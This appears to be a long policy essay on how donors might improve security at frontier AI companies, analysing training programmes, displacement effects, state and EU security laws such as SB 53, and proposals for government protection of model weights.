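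Neither the bootcamps nor Heron seems to have published where their participants now work. The closest thing to alumni data comes from Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs hackathons and a research fellowship. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* mentions a digital forensics specialist who went on to found a company, Asymmetric Security, and another participant who got a job at Anthropic. One alumnus estimated that the fellowship had advanced his career by 1.5 to 2 years. These are successes picked for a fundraising appeal, so they show that such careers happen but give little indication of how often.

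### How Anthropic built its team

The growth of Anthropic's security team is a test of whether companies need this help. In 2022 Ladish was one of its two part-time security staff, and he spent some of that time trying to attract more people to the field. He puts the team at a few dozen in early 2024, but he had left the company in 2022, so he gave that figure as an outsider.

The bootcamps and Heron can't explain the increase because they came later. The community that existed early enough to explain it was loose and mostly unpaid. It had the 2019 post and Ladish and Heim's follow-up, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). Career advisers at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours were steering people towards security, about 100 people met at DEF CON, and Clinton's book club started in April 2023. Ladish mentioned the meeting and the book club in his talk as signs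 of progress.

In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently written while he was at Google, Clinton said that the most senior engineers at the largest technology companies earned $750,000 to $1.5 million a year. He estimated that leaving for a start-up and coming back two years later if it failed would cost about $2 million over a lifetime. But he thought organisations working on important problems could offer a sense of meaning that big technology companies had no good way to counter. Less than a year after announcing the book club, he had left Google and was running Anthropic's security team. Wim van der Schoot, whom Clinton had thanked for prompting him to start the club, now works in security engineering at Anthropic too, according to the AI Security Forum, which both men advise.

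Two people behind one free reading group ended up at Anthropic. That is decent evidence that a community can influence where security people work, though Anthropic was also growing fast and offering Clinton its top security job, which he might have taken without ever having heard of effective altruism. No grant is known to have paid for any of this.

Most of the other few dozen were probably ordinary hires. A well-funded company with an experienced security chief can advertise, pay the market rate and recruit the chief's former colleagues. A young community with a reading group and a few hundred interested people probably supplied at most a minority. This is a guess, since Anthropic hasn't published how its early security staff found their jobs.

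Companies can also turn existing employees into security staff, as Clinton did at Google. Anthropic did something similar when it reassigned product engineers in April 2026. *We need non cybersecurity people too*, a post by a volunteer career mentor, argues that an oversupply of security specialists would not be ideal, and that people who run ordinary infrastructure can also improve security.

The companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each. Each fellow receives a stipend and about $60,000 of computing ($15,000 a month). More than 35 per cent of those in past cohorts then joined the company full time. Security is only one of several subjects, and the published examples concern defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and the misuse of AI for hacking, rather than the theft of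 model weights. OpenAI started a six-month fellowship in September 2026, with stipends and access to its models (Waters 2026, *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*). A donor who funds a similar course for people heading to these companies may be paying part of the companies' recruitment costs.

### What it costs to add one person

A training programme can have three effects. It can add a person to the field who would otherwise have done something else. It can move a security engineer from one employer to another, in which case the old employer loses what the new one gains. Clinton's old team protected the infrastructure of Google's Chrome browser, so his departure was a greater loss to Chrome's users than to the security of Google's AI models. Finally, a programme can change a security team's priorities, for example by supplying someone who insists on planning for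 state attackers.

Programmes usually count placements, which mix all of these together. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and ten of its graduates get security jobs at frontier companies. Seven of them would have been hired anyway, or took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Only three are additions, so the cost per added person is

$1,000,000 / 3 ≈ $333,000,

and not the $100,000 that the programme might put in its annual report. If nine of the ten made no difference, the cost would be $1 million.

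The seven is an assumption, but a simple model of the job market gives a similar number. Take a market of 1,000 security engineers and add ten. Pay falls slightly, by *p* per cent. Suppose that each 1 per cent fall in pay leads employers to hire 5 more people and leads 10 engineers to leave for other work. The market settles when the extra jobs equal the ten newcomers minus the leavers:

5*p* = 10 − 10*p*.

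This gives *p* = 0.67, and employment rises by 5 × 0.67, or about 3.3 people.

The result depends on how employers respond to pay. A rich company that already hires everyone it wants won't hire more people because salaries have dipped, so almost nobody is added. If jobs are unfilled because no suitable candidate exists at any salary, nearly all ten are additional hires. Zabel and Muehlhauser's "seller's market" could mean either that good people are expensive or that they can't be found. The argument that donors can improve security at companies by funding training depends on the second meaning.

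Bootcamps cost little per participant, but many participants never take a security job. If two of the twenty people on the Conjecture course joined a frontier company's security team, and the same share as before, three in ten, would not have done so without the course, it added 0.6 of a person at about $372,000 per added person. If four joined, the cost per added person falls to $186,000.

The donor's $333,000 equals eight months' pay for an Anthropic engineer at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, or between three and five months' pay for someone in Clinton's range for top engineers. An added engineer who stays for three years at $500,000 earns $1.5 million, so the company would spend more than four times as much as the donor. That is a good return if the donation really does add an engineer.

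The comparison also raises the question of why the company doesn't pay. A recruiter who charged a quarter of the first year's salary would cost it $125,000 per hire. Companies already pay for this kind of service, and the programme's $100,000 per placement is a similar price. The three security training grants in the table add up to about $405,000, less than one year's pay for one of Clinton's top engineers. A company that badly wanted more courses like these could easily afford to fund them all.

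A recruit's influence on a team's priorities could be worth more than the recruit's own work. Suppose one of the seven is no more skilled than the candidate who lost out, but persuades the team to move five engineers from routine threats to defence against states. At $500,000 each, that redirects $2.5 million a year, more than the whole programme cost. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected recruits who cared about catastrophic risks to push for this kind of change. But doing so takes some seniority, which favours Heron's kind of applicant over a student. The effect also shrinks as companies start to worry about states for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it had a model worth stealing.

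### Employers that can't match company pay

The case for paying to train or support security staff is strongest at nonprofits, standards bodies and government offices. Clinton noted that nonprofits tend to pay less than private companies and offer worse retirement benefits. Without a donor, a technical job at one of these organisations may stay empty, as Open Philanthropy's did, or go to someone who has never run a secure network. One more person also makes more difference there than at Anthropic, which could reassign 150 engineers in a month. A new hire at a five-person office writing data centre guidance would make up a sixth of the staff, and every company might use the guidance.

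The policy fellowships are the closest existing model. Open Philanthropy placed its first 15 fellows at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and some of its gifts to RAND also paid for policy training. Such placements later drew criticism in the press. The 2022 cohort worked on AI or biosecurity policy, but few of their posts involved protecting model weights. A fellowship that placed experienced security engineers at NIST for two years would be new. At the 2022 average of about $191,000 per fellow, ten fellowships would cost about $1.9 million.

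A government fellowship might not attract the right people. An engineer who could earn $500,000 would give up most of that salary, so the offer would appeal mainly to young people and to those who care deeply about the problem. A fellow may also add the government job to their CV and leave for a frontier company, in which case the donor will have subsidised that company's recruitment.

A donor could reduce the risk of the move instead of paying for it up front. Clinton agreed with another commenter that an organisation's job offers would be more attractive if staff were guaranteed income after it closed. Suppose a donor promises an engineer who joins a new nonprofit a year's pay of $200,000 if it closes. Clinton gave an early start-up only about a 20 per cent chance of surviving five years and being effective. Even if the other 80 per cent all closed, the guarantee would cost $160,000 on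 average, about half of the $333,000 in the earlier example.

### Finding out whether it works

A programme can estimate its effect by comparing the people it accepted with those it narrowly turned down. The second AI Security Bootcamp selected applicants through a written application, a work exercise and an interview, so it could rank them, follow both groups and see who was working in AI security two years later. If the rejected applicants were nearly as likely to be working in the field, the course added little.

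One cohort is far too small to compare participants with rejected applicants. If, say, 60 per cent of participants and 40 per cent of rejected applicants reached a given outcome, an evaluator would need about 95 people in each group, or eight cohorts of 12, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Heron, MATS and the bootcamps would have to pool their records and ask everyone the same questions. A funder that supports several of them could make that a condition of its grants.

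Employers could supply the missing information. For each hire from a programme, the hiring manager knows how long the job had been open, who the second choice was and whether that person was about as good. If the second choice took a security job at another frontier company, the programme has only changed where people work, without increasing the number of security staff. Anthropic could answer these questions about its first few dozen security staff, probably in an afternoon, and a donor considering another training grant should ask it to do so.

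## Advocacy for laws that make companies pay

A company that receives a grant, a published standard or a newly trained engineer still decides how much security to buy. A law can take away part of that decision. Donors can pay people to draft bills, argue for them and help regulators enforce those that become law.

### Why a legal duty avoids displacement

When a law requires a company to take security measures, the company pays their full cost, so no outside money replaces what it would have spent itself. If the law also covers the company's rivals, none of them gains an advantage by spending less.

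This works only if breaking the law costs the company more than obeying it. In the model from the first section, a company values security spending of *s* million dollars at 200·ln(*s*) million and stops at 200. Suppose a law requires measures that cost 300. The extra 100 is worth

200·ln(300/200) ≈ 81

to the company, so obeying leaves it about $19 million worse off. If people outside the company value its security at 100·ln(*s*), as in the OpenAI Foundation example, they gain about $41 million. The law does more good than harm, but a company that looks only at the money will obey it only if it expects cheating to cost more than $19 million. A fine of $1 million would not be enough, even if it were certain. A fine of $138 million would be enough if the company saw a one-in-seven chance of paying it.

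California can fine a company at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year. For Anthropic, that maximum is about $138 million in 2026 and will be at least about $1 billion in 2027, because the company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A public lawsuit may frighten customers and investors more than the fine does.

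The possible return on advocacy is large. If a law made five companies each spend an extra $100 million a year on security, a $2 million campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would add $5 million a year to expected security spending. But nobody can measure a change that small, so funders couldn't check a campaigner's claim to have caused it.

Donors can also displace other people's political money. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules and is tied to three political action committees, said it had raised $80 million by June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of it. A company that already spends heavily on security gains from a rule that makes its rivals do the same, so Anthropic may keep funding this kind of advocacy without donors' help. Donors can add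 more by funding advocacy that Anthropic has no interest in funding, such as arguing for a level of security that Anthropic itself would find burdensome.

### What the laws require

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The Act doesn't define "adequate".

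The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, partly defines the word. Each signatory sets itself a security goal, which can be as low as roughly SL3, and adopts measures to meet it. The code lists what the measures should achieve, such as keeping track of every copy of the weights, encrypting them, vetting staff and having outsiders test the defences. A company may use other methods if they achieve the same ends.

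The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks compliance. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### California

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including how they will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies this and its other main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

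Those words cover both theft and sabotage, by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, so the clause should protect a model that anyone can use through a chatbot if the company hasn't released the weights. The clause doesn't mention algorithmic secrets.

The company chooses its own practices. It may black out details that would help an attacker if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. It may also change the plan, even to remove a promise it finds inconvenient, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it may not break a promise that is still in the plan. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

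The law has two large gaps. A start-up with billions from investors but no product to sell would be exempt from the security clause, however dangerous its model. A company must report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft causes death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy the world's best model for its own use and the company would not have to report it. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the July 2026 break-in under this rule either, since the researchers reached source code and hurt nobody.

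#### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required reasonable cybersecurity protections and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

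Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law before signing it that December. The New York law also mainly requires companies to publish a plan and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. This may matter more than the size of the fines, because the department has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. California's Department of Justice expected to need a total of eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries for its part of SB 53, at about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The department said it couldn't do the work without new funding.

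Illinois went further than either state in one respect, because its SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor will compare the company's claims with its systems.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its power to fine these companies on 2 August 2026. Euractiv reported that the Commission sent developers binding requests for information about their security practices that month. A company that sends false or incomplete answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the security duty. The requests are an early step towards orders that could oblige companies to buy better security, though they don't do so themselves. They also require each company to describe its defences to a regulator, and its engineers could contradict that description.

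Enforcement in California is harder for outsiders to follow. Companies send their assessments of risk from internal use to the state's emergency office in confidence. The office's first annual summary of serious incidents is due in January 2027 and will not name the companies. A penalty would become public, however, because the attorney general must seek it in court.

Donors can help regulators as well as legislators. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests that the AI Office could use. The fund argued that the regulators are small teams that depend on outside expertise, and that without better testing "mandates produce the appearance of safety rather than the substance".

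The two grants concern AI models that manipulate people, and none of the fund's five grants in that half-year was for protecting model weights. A similar grant could pay former penetration testers to help the AI Office read the companies' answers. The Commission has its own budget, so a donor would first want to know why it hadn't hired them. The Commission would also have to keep companies and their major shareholders from funding the people who judge them.

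### Where California's security clause came from

SB 53 is the best case for tracing a donor's role, because California publishes detailed analyses of its bills. Outside groups can sponsor a bill there, which means they bring the idea to a legislator and often help write it. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53.

#### The sponsors and their money

Encode began as a network of student volunteers. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The Omidyar Network also supported SB 53 under its own name.

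The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director also worked there. These careers make it reasonable to ask whether Open Philanthropy's money helped, but they don't show that it did.

Economic Security California Action probably cared more about SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account of the campaign for an earlier bill that also included CalCompute, credits a group of nearly the same name with the idea.

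#### The path of the clause

Before he wrote SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to have cybersecurity safeguards in place before they began training a frontier model. It would also have required outside audits. Its maximum penalty started at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

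SB 53 started in 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, before the security clause was added, so the vote doesn't show support for that clause. Wiener announced the transparency duties on 9 July, after the experts reported. Encode AI (2025) welcomed them the same day as an application of the experts' advice. In its letter of support, the Secure AI Project argued that the duty to publish cybersecurity policies directly mirrored the experts' report. It also described the bill's requirements as minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily.

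That last claim probably helped the bill to pass, but it also suggests that the clause required little new security. Anthropic similarly wrote, in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It thought the bill would be valuable later, when competition might tempt companies to cut back on those practices.

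Industry groups wanted a weaker bill and partly got one. In early September the legislature made the following changes to meet objections:

| Provision | Before the September amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
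| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

The legislature also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The audits were the greatest loss for security, because without them outsiders can't check whether a company follows its published plan. The change for contractors also matters, because the law doesn't protect outside red-teamers who report what they find.

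Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, alleged that OpenAI had tried to weaken the bill in another way. According to fundsforNGOs, OpenAI proposed that companies already following federal agreements or international frameworks should count as complying with California's rules. The enacted law allows a similar exemption only for incident reports, and only where the federal rule is at least as strict. If Calvin's account is right, the sponsors or their allies kept the exemption from covering the security clause.

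#### Where the trail ends

The Berkman Klein Center's speaker profile *Nathan Calvin* describes Calvin as a central figure behind SB 53. He had previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047. Staff and ideas moved from the SB 1047 campaign to the SB 53 campaign, and philanthropists had funded some of the groups involved.

But the legislature's analyses don't identify who wrote the words about model weights, and no known grant was for that clause. Wiener had already covered security in his earlier bill, SB 1047, Newsom had asked for a replacement, and the largest companies had published their own frameworks. California would probably have passed some transparency law without Encode or the Secure AI Project, though perhaps later. Donors may have made a larger difference in 2024, when SB 1047's defeat led to the expert report that SB 53 grew out of. A donor who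 looked only at the bill that passed would miss that effect, though it would be odd to count a veto as a success.

### What US law lets donors pay for

American tax law limits how directly a donor can buy this kind of influence. A public charity may lobby, but not as a substantial part of its work. Many charities choose a fixed scale instead of that vague test. They may spend on lobbying 20 per cent of their first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore use

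$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

for lobbying. Of this, no more than a quarter may go on urging the public to contact legislators.

A private foundation faces a heavy tax if it pays for lobbying. It may still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. It may also fund a specific project, up to the part of the budget that isn't for lobbying. If a $1 million project includes $200,000 of lobbying, the foundation may give up to $800,000. Groups such as Public First Action, which have a different tax status, can lobby without limit, but their donors get no charitable deduction.

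These rules leave foundations a lot of room, because advice to a regulator about a standard usually doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does a balanced study of a policy. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026, sought work on cybersecurity for model weights, duties that companies could be required to accept, and the sound legal drafting of policies. Coefficient Giving usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. A foundation can therefore pay for nearly all the expertise behind a security law and leave asking for votes to other funders.

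That last step can be cheap. Encode and the Secure AI Project together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, well within the $250,000 limit in the example. Politics can also require spending that is forbidden to charities, such as donations to candidates. Encode gave $10,000 to a Utah legislator's campaign just before he introduced a bill it supported, presumably through an arm with another legal status.

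Some donors are reluctant to fund direct lobbying even where they could. The Center for AI Policy existed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors had declined to keep it going and that it would close unless it found money within 30 days. Those donors may have doubted its approach rather than lobbying in general. Either way, a donor willing to fund such work would be less likely to displace other donors than one who funded policy research.

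### Whose money it is

Coefficient Giving argues that the source of a donation matters in policy work, unlike in most charity work, because legislators ask who is paying. A conservative group benefits from donors who are recognisably conservative, and a group in Brussels from European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. A group that wants its largest funder to provide no more than half its budget can accept another dollar from that funder only when somebody else gives one too. A small gift from a donor with the right background may therefore be worth more to such a group than a larger one from Good Ventures.

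#### The reporting of 2023

The best-known criticism of donors' influence on AI policy is Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 report in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics he quoted thought this network of fellows drew attention away from present harms and toward speculative catastrophes, and that rules such as licensing would favour leading companies with ties to the funder. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon ran its programme independently and did not direct the fellows' policy work.

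That December, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, the same year RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND defended its work as independent advice of the kind it has long given governments.

The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected the weights, physically and against hackers. If RAND's staff influenced that provision, a donor had helped create a national disclosure duty well before any state had one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty. Advocacy for an executive order can succeed faster than advocacy for a statute, but a president can quickly undo the result.

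The critics were right that Open Philanthropy had bought influence, since the fellowships existed to put people into government. The replies address the narrower charge that it told the fellows or RAND's researchers what to say, for which there is no good evidence. But a funder that can choose which organisations grow can have influence without giving instructions.

The criticism that these laws favour large companies is partly right for security rules. RAND's SL3 calls for at least two dozen security staff. At $500,000 each, two dozen would cost $12 million a year, which is about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate but 12 per cent of a start-up's first $100 million. California avoided this problem by exempting smaller companies, which left their weights unprotected. No threshold removes both problems, but one based on a model's capabilities would at least tie the security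 requirements to how dangerous the model is.

#### Later disputes

Similar suspicions followed the campaign for SB 53. While Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, Encode filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI then sent Encode a subpoena and had another served on Calvin at home. Fortune's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed" and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics and of demanding his private messages about the bill.

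In 2026 the conservative Washington Examiner reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project, which have links to Democratic donors, were promoting AI safety bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. In Tennessee they ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, although both are based in Washington and San Francisco. Encode replied that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that voters in those states overwhelmingly supported such rules and that much of the interest came from legislators.

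Donors would do better to let grantees publish their names and the amounts they gave. OpenAI's question about who funded Encode would have been much less effective against a group that listed all its donors on its website. Disclosure may attract hostile attention to a donor, but opponents can use secrecy as a reason to discuss the money instead of the bill.

### Documents or protection

ARI objects to SB 53 mainly because it doesn't require companies to be safe. A company can comply by writing a weak security plan and following it. ARI wanted a federal law to set minimum safety measures and let agencies write standards that companies must meet.

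The law may even encourage weak plans. Suppose a company has published a plan that commits it to $240 million of security measures. In the earlier model, keeping that promise leaves it about $3.5 million worse off than spending $200 million. A $1 million fine would be too small to make it keep the promise. The $10 million fine in the earlier version of the bill would have been enough if the company thought its chance of being caught was above about 35 per cent. But the company can avoid either fine by promising only $200 million, or by replacing the number with a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards". Google DeepMind's framework recommends particular RAND levels for particular capabilities, and a company with cautious lawyers might now prefer to be less specific.

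Publication is also less useful for security than for most topics, because a company can't fully describe its defences without helping attackers. Redactions reduce that risk but leave the public with little to judge. California's business groups warned that criminals or foreign states might steal even the confidential summaries from the emergency office.

In defense of these laws, Anthropic argues that a duty to follow a published plan stops companies from quietly abandoning their promises when competition increases. This is a real benefit, because a company that wants to weaken or drop its promises must now do so publicly and give its reasons. The benefit is greatest where the existing promises are already strong.

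SB 53 also protects staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents, which probably includes many security engineers. They can tell the attorney general about a violation of the company's published plan or a serious danger to the public, and the company may not retaliate. It must also let them report anonymously inside the company, update them every month and show the reports to its directors every quarter. Letting staff take warnings like those at OpenAI to the attorney general may improve security more than the published plan does.

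In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi published, Revanur defended state laws on political grounds, arguing that a law needn't transform the industry to be worth passing, because each one raises the bar for the next. Her best example is Illinois, which passed the audit requirement that California had dropped. New York is a counterexample, because its governor used California's weaker law as the model for cutting back a stronger bill.

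The sponsors of SB 53 don't seem to regard it as enough. In *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, published by Steyer's campaign, Beckstead praised Steyer for supporting "mandatory minimum safety standards" and requiring safety tests before a model goes on the market. ARI wants something similar, so the two groups disagree more about whether to accept a weaker law first than about the goal.

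Audits could connect the two approaches if auditors have a specific standard to measure against. If an auditor in Illinois can only check a company against the company's own vague plan, the company will pass easily. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would be a much better test, and a regulator could require a company to explain each control it had left out. A donor who has already paid for a standard might therefore get more from it by paying a few lawyers to work out how a state could write it into the audit rules before 2028.

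## Asking the state to provide the protection

A law can make a company spend more on security, but the company can't buy some of what it would need to stop a leading intelligence service. Donors have funded research and proposals that call for the US government to provide what companies can't buy. If the government agrees, taxpayers will pay far more than the donors did.

### What only a government can do

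Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could use private money to reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to require active help from national security agencies.

Part of that help is secret intelligence. A company knows only about the attacks it detects on its own network. Ladish points out that most targets in leaked NSA records have never appeared in public reports of break-ins, which suggests victims rarely detect a state's operation. An agency with a source inside the attacking service may learn of a theft before the victim does, but it can give a classified warning only to people with security clearances.

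The clearance process also protects a company. A government investigator can look into an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and travel, and an applicant who lies may face legal penalties. The SL5 Task Force doubts that companies can match this on their own. Gekker and colleagues describe a lighter option, in which an investigator does some of the checks, such as looking for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. That may suit AI companies better, since many of their engineers are foreign citizens. Nevo thinks stronger screening may need exemptions from employment law, and cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent.

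Intelligence agencies can also test a company with methods that would be illegal for a hired tester. Nevo proposes an exercise every three months in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA try to break in using unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and an employee's login. But agencies also need unpublished flaws for their own spying, so the NSA may not want to reveal one to a company that will promptly fix it.

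Finally, a government can deter attackers by threatening sanctions or diplomatic retaliation. Experts in the 2026 study ranked a deterrence strategy as most important. Such a strategy would protect every company at once, including those with poor defences. Gekker and colleagues suggest a detailed internal policy, most of it classified, and a shorter public statement that leaves the exact response vague. They note that no government office is currently responsible for this work, and warn that a public threat reveals to other countries which assets the United States considers valuable and vulnerable.

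Deterrence is also difficult because the United States spies on other countries too. In 2015 it agreed with China that neither would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, but the agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage. Model weights are both a trade secret and a military asset. A foreign intelligence service that copied them for its own use could call this normal spying, and American officials would need to explain why they were punishing it.

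### The case against public help

The companies can afford a great deal of security themselves. Anthropic's $131 billion in hand would cover the cost of a $20 billion data centre several times. The companies also chose to build the models that attract spies, and they keep the profits. Taxpayers who pay to guard those models subsidise some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

This is a good argument about who should pay, but it doesn't settle who should do the work. A bank attracts robbers by holding cash, and it pays for its own vault and guards. But it relies on the police to investigate a robbery, and nobody expects it to hold off an army. Anthropic can afford the CIA's help but can't legally do that work itself, so the government could provide the help and charge the company for it.

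A more awkward objection is that the government has failed to protect its own secrets. Ladish recounts how Chinese hackers went through less secure contractors to steal plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion. They also stole 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which held the forms that applicants for security clearances fill in. Those forms ask about matters such as debts and romantic relationships. If AI researchers had to apply for clearances, the government would hold a similar file on each of them, which a foreign spy could use for blackmail.

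Ladish concludes from this record that the government shouldn't take over the job alone. He thinks it has the best attackers, while the best defenders work at technology companies, which can pay them more. He favors a partnership, though he admits he has no clear plan for one.

He also worries about a government with exclusive control over very powerful AI. The risk grows with how much help the state gives. A threat briefing gives officials little control over a company, but a government that owns the building where the weights are kept, and decides who may enter, could shut the company out of its own model. Ladish favours having fewer sites because each one is a possible point of failure, but having only a few government sites would make it easier for officials to abuse their control.

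One response is to share control among several countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project led by the United States and its allies that would train frontier models at facilities with extensive security controls. He argues that it could be more legitimate than a purely national project and less prone to misuse. But it might be harder to defend, because each partner brings its own staff and suppliers, and the thieves who stole F-35 data got in through the weaker members of a large project.

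### Dividing the bill

The obvious compromise is for companies to pay for protection against ordinary threats while the state deals with the rest. The dividing line would be at SL4, based on the estimate by Gekker and colleagues.

The earlier model of a company's security spending shows how the government should offer its help. In it, the company spends $200 million, while the best level for everyone, including people outside the company, is $300 million.

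If the government provides free security that can replace what the company buys, it displaces the company's own spending just as a donor's gift would.

Now suppose the government helps only companies that keep spending 200 themselves. Total security rises to 300. As in the example of a legal duty, the extra 100 is worth about 81 to the company and 41 to everyone else. The total benefit of 122 exceeds the cost, but it is still a poor deal for taxpayers, who pay 100 for a public benefit of 41. If the government also charges the company 80, the company is slightly better off than before, and taxpayers pay only 20 for the same public benefit.

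On these invented numbers, the state should set a minimum for the company's own security spending and then charge the company for most of the protection the state adds. The right charge depends on how much of the benefit goes to the company. A company gains almost nothing from protection against a backdoor that a foreign government is saving for a war, so the state would have to pay nearly all of that cost.

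A rule that made the state responsible for "state attacks" would be hard to apply, since a foreign spy can use the same unpatched server as a criminal. After a break-in, the company would have an incentive to blame a foreign government. A better rule would list the measures the company is responsible for, such as RAND's controls for SL3, and require an inspector to check them before the government adds any protection of its own.

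Gekker and colleagues also suggest ways to pay without building anything for the companies, including tax incentives and a promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level. The promise to buy looks better because the government can withhold the order until an inspector has confirmed the level. A tax break would reward a company for spending on security, whether or not that spending produced good security.

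### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo's essay for IFP is the most detailed public proposal for a government programme. He wants the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead two to three years of work across many agencies.

| Area | Main work | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the companies' code, rewrite insecure parts, prove that key components behave correctly | NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the military research agency DARPA |
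| Hardware | Share the government's anti-tampering technology with chip designers, fund research, trace supply chains | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department, CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| People | Develop screening, advise on access controls, protect threatened staff | CISA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build pilots, then build full-size data centres | Defense and Energy Departments, CAISI |
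| Shared operations | Attack the companies' defences, collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

Nevo thinks each item would help even if nobody coordinated the whole plan. This makes the plan more realistic, because an agency can start on a code audit without waiting for the White House. But it also means the cheap items could go ahead while the data centres never do.

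#### Pilots, then full-size centres

The facilities work would begin with a feasibility study of construction requirements, legal powers and whether existing sites could be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train large ones. A pilot facility could serve government users and, in an emergency, shelter a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

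The shelter is useful, but it may come too late for some models. A company trains a model for months on its ordinary systems, and a spy already inside can copy the weights before anyone recognises the danger. Only a full-size centre could protect a model throughout training. Nevo wants the government to own such centres and run them through partnerships with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

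He puts the cost at "tens of billions" and gives no breakdown. That means at least $20 billion, about five times what Coefficient Giving has directed in grants to all its causes since 2014 (just over $4 billion). At their 2024 rate of giving, all the donors in AI safety and security together would need between 27 and 44 years to give that much. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is nominally large enough, but the Foundation would be paying to protect a company it partly owns.

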